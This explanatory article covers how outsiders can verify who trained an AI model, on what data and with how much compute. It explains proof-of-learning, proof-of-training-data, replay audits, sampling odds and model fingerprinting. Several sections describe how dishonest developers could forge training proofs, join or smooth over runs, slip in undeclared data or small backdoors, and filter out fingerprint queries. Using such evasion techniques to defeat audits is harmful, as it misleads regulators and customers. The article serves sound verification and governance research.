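# Verifying who trained an AI model, what data went into it and what it produced

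## What does it mean to verify a claim about an AI model?

Verifying a claim about an AI model means replacing the developer's word with evidence that an outsider can check. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by running a training program on a large body of data. For the biggest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. The finished file doesn't record who ran the program, which books or photographs went into it or how much computation it took, and you can learn even less about a model from a paragraph of text it produced. Customers, courts and regulators therefore mostly rely on what the developer tells them.

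*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes verification from assessment. Assessing a model means answering an open question about it, such as what data went into it, whereas verifying means trying to confirm or refute a specific claim that connects a given model to a given dataset. The paper lists 24 research questions about verification, grouped under data, computing power, models and deployment, and warns that many of the tools it discusses are still hypothetical. The prover, usually the developer or the operator of a data centre, makes a claim and supplies the evidence. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or another state, checks the claim.

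Most of this work concerns a model's history rather than its character. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why: techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to convince another party of anything, whereas a verifier could check, now or fairly soon, the amount of computing power, the location of the chips and the origin of the training data.

### The claims

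Claims about an AI model are of roughly five kinds. The first concerns who trained it, for instance that the weights came from the developer's own training run and were not copied from somebody else's model. The second concerns the data, for instance that the model learned only from licensed text. The third concerns the amount of computing power, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), which matters because some rules apply only above a certain total. The fourth concerns which model produced a particular output. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives an everyday example in which a customer pays for a strong model over the internet, the provider runs a cheaper one, and the difference in quality may be hard to notice. The fifth is that something did not happen, such as training on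 a certain archive, a run above an agreed size, or secret use of a data centre.

Negative claims are the hardest to verify. A developer can show that a training run took place with one good record of it, but to show that no other run took place, it needs a record of everything its chips did and some assurance that it has no other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared computations happened as described, that they have the required properties (such as using no forbidden data), that the known data centres ran no large computations beyond those declared, and that nobody is running a large hidden data centre. A party that only wants to prove something it did can skip some of these checks, but one that wants to prove restraint needs all four. Because a cheat will target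 the weakest check, the whole arrangement is about as good as that check.

Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Verification is harder below that scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

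Some claims that sound positive are actually negative. "We trained this model with less than a certain number of FLOP" implies that no further training went unrecorded. A negative claim is easier to verify about one model than about a whole company. If a verifier can account for every training step from the random initial weights to the final ones, little room remains for training on a forbidden archive. However, Reuel and colleagues report that the leading protocol of this type, by Choi and colleagues, can miss small additions of harmful data.

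### What the verifier gets to see

Auditors usually describe access with terms borrowed from software testing (black-box, grey-box and white-box), but they define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines grey-box access as a limited view of a model's inner workings and white-box access as a full one, and puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access is what a company has when it deploys someone else's model (logs and prompts but no weights), and white-box access includes the training data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically does not include the training data. A "white-box audit" may therefore lack the data needed to check a claim about what a model was trained on, so it is safer to state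 what the verifier has access to.

A verifier who has access only to a model's outputs sends questions and reads answers, as any customer can. This provides evidence about the actual system on offer, and an auditor can use one standard procedure on many models. But the verifier sees none of the computation behind an answer.

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picking one. If the provider shares these probabilities, the verifier gets a much more precise measurement from each question. The same precision would help anyone who wants to copy the model's design. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture.

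Access to the weights lets a verifier compare two models number by number, or run the model on its own machines. Under a more limited arrangement, the verifier can run any test on the weights but cannot copy them. Even complete weights are only the result of training, so checking a claim about how training went requires training records: checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way), the data in the order it was used, the code and the settings. Normally only the developer has these. *AI Forensics* describes the typical outside regulator as arriving after the event with black-box access and depending on the developer for any further access.

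The last kind of access is physical access to the data centre, including its power lines and network cables. It matters mainly for negative claims, because a meter or a device on a cable can detect work that the prover left out of its records.

### Commitments and proofs

Most schemes rest on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one digit of the file produces a very different string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights or training data today, keep the file private, and reveal it next year to an inspector, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The published hash is called a commitment. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must reveal nothing about the contents (hiding), and the prover must be unable to open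 it later to different contents (binding). A bare hash hides the contents poorly if they are easy to guess, so in practice the prover mixes in a random string before hashing. A commitment shows what the prover asserted and when, but not whether the assertion is true.

A training run may leave a million records, and a prover can commit to all of them with one string by building a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To show later that a record belongs to the tree, the prover hands over the record and about twenty hashes, because halving a million about twenty times gives one. The tree also helps to settle disputes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the training, builds its own tree of checkpoints and compares its root with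 the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two sides binary search the trees for the first training step where their checkpoints differ.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce it. Like a commitment, a signature shows who vouched for a statement but not whether the statement is right.

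A checking procedure is complete if an honest prover with a true claim always passes, and sound if a dishonest prover with a false claim never does. Completeness here doesn't mean that the prover declared everything. Real tests are neither perfectly complete nor perfectly sound, so they fail some honest provers and pass some dishonest ones. Loosening a test so that fewer honest provers fail also makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

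A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the textbook example, the verifier is colour-blind and has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. The prover wants to convince her that the colours differ without telling her which ball is which. She hides the balls behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. A prover who sees the colours is always right, while one who is bluffing guesses right half the time and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The verifier ends up sure that the balls differ in colour but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers can do the same for statements like "these committed weights, applied to this question, give this answer", without revealing the weights, but this takes a lot of computation for large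 models.

A trusted execution environment achieves something similar with hardware. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner, and the chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software it has loaded. In one use described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer brings a secret model and an evaluator brings secret test questions. Both read the code that will run the model on the questions, and each learns only the final result. The parties have to trust the chip and its maker. The Board does not expect the secrecy to hold against everything a state could do.

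### Why honest computations disagree

Many checks rely on replay, in which the verifier repeats part of the recorded computation and compares the results. Large models often give different results when the same computation is repeated, so any replay method has to allow for these differences.

The cause is rounding. Chips store decimal numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Just above 1, the numbers that BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In the more precise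 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

A model's answer depends on an enormous number of such sums, and the chip splits each long sum into blocks. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software version and, above all, the batch, which is the set of requests that the server handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size produces different blocks, which changes the order of addition. The number of other people using a service at the same moment can therefore change the answer a user gets. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this varying load as the main reason commercial services give inconsistent answers even when the random element in word choice is switched off. Willison (2025) quotes the passage and also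 reports the paper's remark that the problem is not limited to graphics chips.

The differences start tiny but grow. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another run of the same model on the same question "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A model that always picks the most likely word then writes a different word, which can change everything after it. They ran four models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 but did not vary in FP32.

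A verifier can try to remove the differences or tolerate them. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the basic chip routines so that batch size no longer affects the results, which are identical as long as the model, the software and the chip type stay fixed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* gets identical training results on three different types of Nvidia chip by having the trainer log its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow, but the models in that experiment (ResNet-50 and GPT-2) are tiny by present standards. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that verifiers will still need statistical tests that tolerate harmless variation, because real services mix chips and software. But a dishonest prover can try to hide a real change within the variation these tests allow.

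### Checking a sample

Replaying an entire training run costs about as much as the run did, so verifiers check samples. Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false. A record drawn at random is then honest with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. In its example, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, since 0.999 to the power of 3,200 is about 0.04. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so the same 3,200 checks work for a million records or a trillion. This is why people think it is feasible to supervise a large data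 centre.

The formula holds only if the prover committed to the records before it could predict which ones the verifier would sample. A prover that had not committed could repair a record once it knew the verifier was about to check it, and one that could predict the sample could falsify only the records outside it. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If the margin for rounding lets half of the false records pass, the 96% drops to about 80%.

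Sampling is also much better at catching frequent false records than isolated ones. If one record in ten thousand is false, the 3,200 checks have only a 27% chance of finding one, and if one in a million is false, the chance is 0.3%. Baker and colleagues point out that if a prover presents pieces of different training runs as one continuous run, the discrepancies appear only at the joins, and a random sample will probably miss them. They suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment instead. Records that the prover never committed to are not in the sample at all.

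### Having trained a model and owning it

Reuel and colleagues list ownership disputes among the uses of a proof of training. If weights are leaked or stolen, the developer can produce a training history, which ideally the thief cannot do. At best, though, the proof shows that a party carried out the computation that led to these weights, and an early commitment can show that the party held the training record by a certain date.

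Legal ownership is a separate question that depends on contracts and local law. An engineer may have run the training as an employee, a contractor may have run it for a client, or a company may have started from another company's weights under a licence that restricts what it can do with the resulting model. Replaying the training gives the same result in all these cases, regardless of who owns the model. A company that bought a model outright may own it without having any training records.

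## Can a developer prove that it trained a model, and on what data?

A developer can give good evidence that it trained a model if it kept detailed records and lets a verifier repeat parts of the run. Proving which data went in is harder, and the published methods can miss small amounts of undeclared data.

Both kinds of proof rely on the fact that training happens in steps. The program starts from random weights. At each step it takes a batch of data, calculates the loss (a number that measures how badly the model predicts the batch) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

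W(t) = W(t − 1) − η × g(t),

where W(t) stands for the weights after step t, g(t) is the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. Anyone who has the weights before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and see whether it leads to the weights that the developer recorded.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for proving that a developer trained a model. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which items of the dataset went into each batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. After training, the prover encrypts this transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief then can't copy the proof or claim to have published it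 first.

The verifier starts with the first checkpoint. If the developer claims to have begun from random weights, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare that checkpoint with the distribution such weights normally come from. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. In experiments with two image classifiers, the test flagged the weights as non-random after only about seven training steps for one and a single step for the other. If the run started from an existing model, the developer has to supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to random weights.

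Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the dataset). For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps and accepts the segment if its result is within a tolerance, δ, of the recorded one. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest training tends to proceed in small ones, whereas a forger who invents checkpoints still has to reach the final weights and will probably leave a big jump.

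The tolerance is needed because of the rounding differences described earlier. To measure their effect, the researchers divided the replay error by the distance between two models trained separately on the same data from different random starts. An error near 1 therefore means that the replayed model is about as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. For a small image classifier, replaying one step gave an error of 0.001, while replaying the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches gave 0.955. Using deterministic routines reduced the full-run error only to 0.569, and it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to restart from recorded checkpoints before the errors build up, rather than rerun the whole training and compare the final weights. In these tests, one checkpoint per epoch was enough,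 and developers commonly save those anyway.

This is meant to show ownership because a thief who copies a model gets its final weights but not the path that led to them. The idea comes from proof-of-work, the mechanism behind Bitcoin, in which the solution to a puzzle is evidence that somebody used computing power to find it. The thief could produce a path by training a model from scratch, but then the theft would have saved no computation. The alternative is to work backwards from the final weights. Jia and colleagues argued that undoing a step takes at least as much computation as performing it, and that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so finding the original one is hopeless. They therefore claimed that a forger could succeed, but only by using at least as much computation as the honest developer.

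### Forged proofs

The claim about how much work a forgery takes turned out to be wrong. Later in 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) reported a way to generate a valid proof with significantly less work than an honest one requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included all seven people behind the original proposal, tried to reproduce this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). One of the methods didn't work for them, and another worked only when the verifier chose loose settings. But they also demonstrated their own forgeries, which succeeded under many settings and took a fraction of the work of the earlier ones.

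The tolerance is a large part of the problem. It must be wide enough to accept honest steps despite noise from chips and software, which varies with the equipment and the stage of training. A fixed tolerance that is wide enough for the noisiest honest step is too wide for the others, so false steps can pass. Fang and colleagues proved that every step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest results, but nobody knows how to calculate it because that would take a precise model of the noise. They also tried scaling the tolerance to the size of each step. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they don't claim that it would stop new ones.

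The rule for choosing segments was another weakness. A forger would know that the verifier replayed the largest moves, and so could make those valid and put the false ones elsewhere.

Even with a perfect tolerance and a full replay, nobody has proved that a person who knows the final weights can't find a valid path to them that takes less computation than the original training. Fang and colleagues reduce this question to open problems in learning theory, though they found no practical attack of this kind.

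A transcript is weak evidence in an ownership dispute if it first appears after the weights have leaked, because the leaked weights may be all a forger needs. In that case, an early commitment to the checkpoints and dataset matters more than the replay. Fang and colleagues also see commitments as a promising fix, but Reuel and colleagues still list proof of learning as an open problem.

### Proof-of-training-data

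Proof-of-learning would not be enough for a regulator who wants to know what data a model learned from, even if forging a proof took a lot of computation. That would deter a thief, who wants to save computation, but a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more than honest training required. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets two stricter conditions. It must be infeasible for the prover to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training, and the verifier should be able to tell if the checkpoints didn't come from the declared data. The paper's protocol, which builds on a wider scheme by Shavit for monitoring large training runs, gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The paper presents the protocol as a set of heuristics, without a proof of security.

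To meet the first condition, the prover gives up control over the starting weights and the order of the data. It hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data items, H is the hash function, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The result, s, seeds two public random generators, one for the starting weights and one for the order in which the training program must read the data. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

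If the prover later changes even one character in one document, it gets a different seed, different starting weights and a completely different data order. It can't swap in a more innocuous dataset after training, because the new order won't match the traces that the old one left in the checkpoints. The prover also has to fix its data before it knows what the weights will be when each item is used, which makes it hard to design items that push the weights towards a chosen result. The argument that nobody can search for a convenient starting point is informal. It assumes that different starting points lead to very different final weights, which is true of neural networks but not of some other models, such as simple linear ones.

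The traces come from memorisation. A model usually predicts text that it has just trained on a little better than comparable text that it has never seen. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of an item d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

and look at how much it rises from one checkpoint to the next. In honest runs the rise was greatest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the item. Memorisation then faded as training went on. Membership inference, which outsiders use to test for their own data, usually has only the finished model to work with. Here the verifier has checkpoints from just before and just after the event, so it can also tell roughly when the model saw an item.

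To test the declared order, the verifier takes a sample from one segment and counts how many items rose by more than the median item in the whole training set. If the declared order is false, each item has an even chance of doing so, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000.

A similar test gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the prover could have skipped. Suppose the verifier finds the level below which 10% of held-out items fall. A skipped item behaves like a held-out item, so it also has a 10% chance of falling below that level, while an item the model trained on has a smaller chance. If 4% of the segment's items fall below the level, the prover can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

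These tests take little enough compute that the verifier can run them on every segment. With a 1% sample, they need about four loss calculations per sampled item, each taking about a third as much compute as training on the item, so the total is about 1.3% of the compute used in the original run. The verifier also looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out data and unusually large changes in the weights. It then replays the suspicious segments. It also replays some segments chosen at random, because none would stand out if the prover cheated equally in all of them.

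The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested the memorisation effect on three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

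They then simulated four ways of cheating:

- **Joining two runs.** A developer could report the beginning of one run and the end of another, and so hide whatever the second model learned before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data that came before it.
- **Smoothing over the join.** Artificial checkpoints hid the jump in the weights and any irregularity in the held-out loss. But these checkpoints lacked the usual trace of recent data, and a 1% sample was enough to reveal this.
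- **Skipping declared data.** The researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Across 20 random seeds, the test consistently distinguished honest segments from those with even small omissions. A bad result here is a reason to replay the segment, since the test gives only an upper limit on what the prover skipped.
- **Adding undeclared data.** The researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% of code from GitHub to a single segment. The memorisation test noticed nothing. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, however, and replaying it gave a clearly different result.

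The protocol would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Choi and colleagues conclude that it can't yet detect copyright violations or a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some behaviour) that a developer planted with a few examples. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. They warn that combining attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack separately.

### Why "nothing else was used" is harder to prove

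A verifier can check that a developer used certain data by sampling items from the declared dataset and looking for their traces in the checkpoints. Each item provides some evidence, and a small sample represents the rest. Checking that the developer used no other data is harder, because the verifier would have to test items that it doesn't have and may not know exist. Its only possible evidence is a mismatch between the declared computation and the recorded weights. To detect one, it must replay the segment of training where the mismatch occurs, and the mismatch must be larger than the tolerance.

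Even a tiny amount of data can matter in practice. A book of 100,000 tokens would make up about 0.02% of one segment in the GPT-2 experiment. The smallest addition the researchers tested was 5% of a segment, roughly 250 times as much. If the book causes no visible jump in the weights, a verifier who replays two of the 18 segments at random has only an 11% chance of even picking the segment that contains it.

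A perfect replay can confirm that the developer trained on the files it committed to, but not where those files came from. They might include summaries of a forbidden archive, or text generated by another model that was trained on it. If a run began from an existing model that has no transcript, the verifier also learns nothing about what data that model was trained on. A developer that wants to prove it did not train on certain data therefore needs an unbroken record back to random weights, and somebody has to inspect the dataset as well as its hashes.

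### Replay without a tolerance

Much of this trouble would go away if honest replays always gave identical numbers, because the verifier could then compare hashes and reject any difference.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a rounding log that lets an auditor exactly reproduce the training of small models on a different chip. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from two different chips may differ in the last digits, but rounding usually removes the difference. Occasionally the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one would be rounded up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever its value is close enough to a boundary for this to happen, and the auditor rounds the same way.

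The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step, fewer than one in ten million of those in the log. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 MB per step, while a proof-of-learning that saved the weights at every step would need 2.78 GB. But at this rate, one pass over the short Shakespeare text in the experiment would produce about 40 GB of logs for a model of less than half a gigabyte.

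The main drawback is that the auditor must repeat the entire run. The auditor also needs the data and the weights, which a developer of a closed model may not want to share. A client who can call on several auditors needs only one of them to be honest. The trainer retains a little freedom because it writes the log that the auditor follows. The paper considers this freedom too small to plant a chosen backdoor but leaves a full analysis to future work.

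If the auditor and the trainer end up with different weights, someone must decide who is right, preferably without training the model a third time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute to a single arithmetic operation. Most of the team work at Gensyn, whose business is a network of untrusted chips. In their set-up, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers, and a referee with little computing power, perhaps the client itself, settles any disagreement.

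Both providers send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ. The providers then repeat the training from the last checkpoint they agreed on to the first one they didn't, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they find the first training step at which they disagree. With 100 checkpoints per round, a run of a million steps takes three rounds. A training step consists of many operations, mostly matrix multiplications, so the providers next send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs don't, and computes that operation itself. Any provider that reported an output that differs from the referee's is wrong. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

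Comparing providers' results only works if honest providers always get the same result. Arun and colleagues ensure this with software that makes every chip do its additions in the same order. The software slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and training or running a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by about 60%. Since at least two providers do the whole job, the total computation is more than double that of an unchecked run, but less than ten times. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

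The guarantee fails if all the providers are dishonest. If they agree on the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. The method suits a client who rents computing power and can hire two competing suppliers. It is much less practical for a leading AI company, because a second party would need as many chips as the company and a copy of its data and code.

### How much to store and how much to replay

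A checkpoint must contain everything that influences the next training step. Besides the weights, this includes the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint stores three numbers per weight. At four bytes per number, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 840 GB per checkpoint, and 1,000 checkpoints take about 840 TB.

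The developer could reduce the total to 140 TB by saving only the weights, in a 16-bit format. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that a replay from the weights alone may diverge from the original run, so they also save the optimizer state, the random number generator state, and the positions in the dataset and the learning-rate schedule.

The 1,000 checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments, and replaying one segment takes 0.1% of the original computation. The number of segments the verifier has to replay depends on how much of the run is false. The table shows how many it must replay for a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, if it chooses at random and never picks the same one twice.

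| False segments out of 1,000 | Segments to replay | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 29 | 3% |
| 10 | about 260 | 26% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the verifier's computation but requires more storage. If cheating affects 1% of the run and the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000, the verifier still needs to replay about 300 segments. Each is only a tenth as long, so the total replayed falls from 26% of the run to 3%, while storage rises to more than 8 PB.

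In Verde, the providers keep only a few checkpoints and regenerate the ones in between when a dispute arises. With 20 checkpoints per round they have to repeat less than 6% of the run, and with 100 less than 1.1%. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for a single prover. The verifier would choose a segment and ask the prover to retrain it while saving checkpoints at shorter intervals, then repeat this until the remaining segment was small enough for the verifier to check. This would help verifiers who don't own the necessary hardware.

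### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The largest models in the experiments so far have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues replayed a total of 2,100 training steps on models of this size and reproduced the results bit for bit. These were fine-tuning runs, in which a provider adapts an existing model for a client. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the checkpoints are much smaller than in the 70-billion-parameter example.

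In their system, the provider commits to a record of every training step and to regular checkpoints before the auditor draws a random sample of steps to check. The full design takes its random numbers from a public source so that neither side can influence the draw, but the prototype generated them locally. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor caught a false report of how far the weights had moved in a randomly chosen step. It also caught false loss figures and skipped updates, but in those tests the researchers had told it which steps to check. If an auditor checks 10 out of 200 steps, its chance of picking at least one bad step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

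To improve these odds, Xia and colleagues returned to the idea of checking unusual steps more often, which had caused trouble for proof-of-learning. They choose part of the sample at random, so that a provider can't be sure any step will go unchecked. The method worked better for altered learning rates than for skipped updates. In 200-step runs, the group of most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 steps in which the researchers had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. Compared with plain random sampling, the method cut audit time on a smaller model by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers also used their knowledge of which steps they had altered to decide how many to check. A real auditor wouldn't have this information, so the method would probably save less time in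 practice.

Other recent work aims to reduce what the verifier needs. According to Xia and colleagues, a 2026 system called Hawkeye can exactly reproduce the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's chips on an ordinary processor, which might let a verifier check disputed operations without owning the same chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify how well a finished model performs on test text that the auditor picks but, by design, does not cover how the model was trained. None of this work checks a full training run at the scale of the leading companies. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts cryptographic proof-of-training among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would need. He also notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

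Choi and colleagues say that their proof-of-training-data protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, such as attempted solutions to a problem, and a scoring program or another model rewards the good ones. The protocol doesn't work here because its seed depends on hashes of the whole dataset, which doesn't exist when training starts.

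A developer could still commit to each batch of examples as the model produces it. This would fix the contents and the date, but it wouldn't show that the model had written the examples. To check that, the verifier would have to regenerate the examples as well as replay the weight updates, starting from the same checkpoint and the same random numbers. The work by Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS on making models give identical answers regardless of server load is useful here too. Some inputs can't be replayed, such as a web page that has since changed or a human grader's judgement. The developer would have to record these at the time, and the verifier would need some separate reason to believe the record.

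## Can an outsider show that one model was copied from another?

An outsider can often show that a model reuses another model's weights, sometimes with a risk of error far below one in a million. It is much harder to show that a developer trained its model on a rival model's answers. Companies have accused rivals of this many times since 2025, but they have not published evidence that outsiders could check.

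People use "copied" for three relations between models. Two models may have exactly the same weights. One may be a descendant of the other, made by taking the original weights and fine-tuning them, cutting parts out (pruning), rounding them to fewer digits (quantization) or averaging them with another model's weights (merging). Or one may be a student of the other, which started from its own random weights and learned from the other's answers (distillation).

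| Relation | What the models share | Main evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Every number | Matching hashes | Both files |
| Descendant | Weights inherited from the original | Similar weights, planted marks, memory of the training order | The suspect's weights, or its outputs plus something only the owner knows |
| Student | Habits and answers | Traces of watermarked text, records of who asked for the answers | The suspect's outputs, or the supplier's logs |

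Comparing hashes settles the case of identical files but not of altered ones, so most of the research is about descendants.

### Marks planted in advance

A developer can prepare for a dispute by hiding a mark in its model before release. Uchida and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in the weights themselves. The owner picks a secret table of random numbers X and reads bit j from the weights w as

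bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

A model's owner can mark it by hiding a string of bits in its weights. During training, the program adds a penalty to the loss whenever a bit comes out wrong. A network has so many weights that very small shifts can set all the bits, and the model works about as well as before. An unrelated model matches each bit half the time, so it matches a 64-bit string about once in 18 billion billion tries. In tests on image classifiers, the mark survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the weights. But the owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the mark, and a company that offers a copy only through a paid service won't hand them over.

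Secret question-and-answer pairs can help show that one model was copied from another. Adi and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to a set of odd pictures. *Instructional Fingerprinting* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. The owner fine-tunes the model to give particular replies to strange prompts. Later the owner sends those prompts to a suspect service, as any customer could, and counts the expected replies.

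Suppose the owner planted ten pairs, and an unrelated model would give each secret answer by chance one time in 1,000. The suspect gives three of the ten. There are 120 ways to choose three pairs out of ten, so the probability of at least three matches in an innocent model is about

120 × (1/1,000)³ × (999/1,000)⁷ ≈ 0.00000012,

or one in 8.4 million. A single match would mean little, since 1% of innocent models would produce one. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate. If innocent models give each answer one time in 100, three matches happen about once in 8,800 models, and an owner who scans a public library of 100,000 models should expect about eleven false alarms. The calculation further assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten variations of one question would not count as ten pieces of evidence.

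The owner can also make the chance rate part of the design. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, start with an ordinary-looking question and have the model list possible next tokens by probability. They skip the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and pick the secret answer at random from the next k. The answer is then sensible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% in the original model. Because the pick was random, a model trained without knowledge of it can't match more than one time in k on average. If the owner plants M pairs and claims the model when more than m match, the false positive rate is at most

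exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

In the main experiments k was 3, a very cautious assumption about innocent models. Even so, if there are 16 pairs and all of them match, the bound is below one in a million. If later training has erased half of the pairs, the owner needs about 250 pairs to reach the same bound.

Owners also need many pairs because once they have shown a pair in public, anyone who hosts a copy can filter out that question. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to treat every pair as used up after one test. They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, without a noticeable loss of quality, while earlier methods managed a few hundred at most. Many of the pairs survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. Pairs built from random characters do less harm to the model, but a host can recognise such questions and refuse to answer them.

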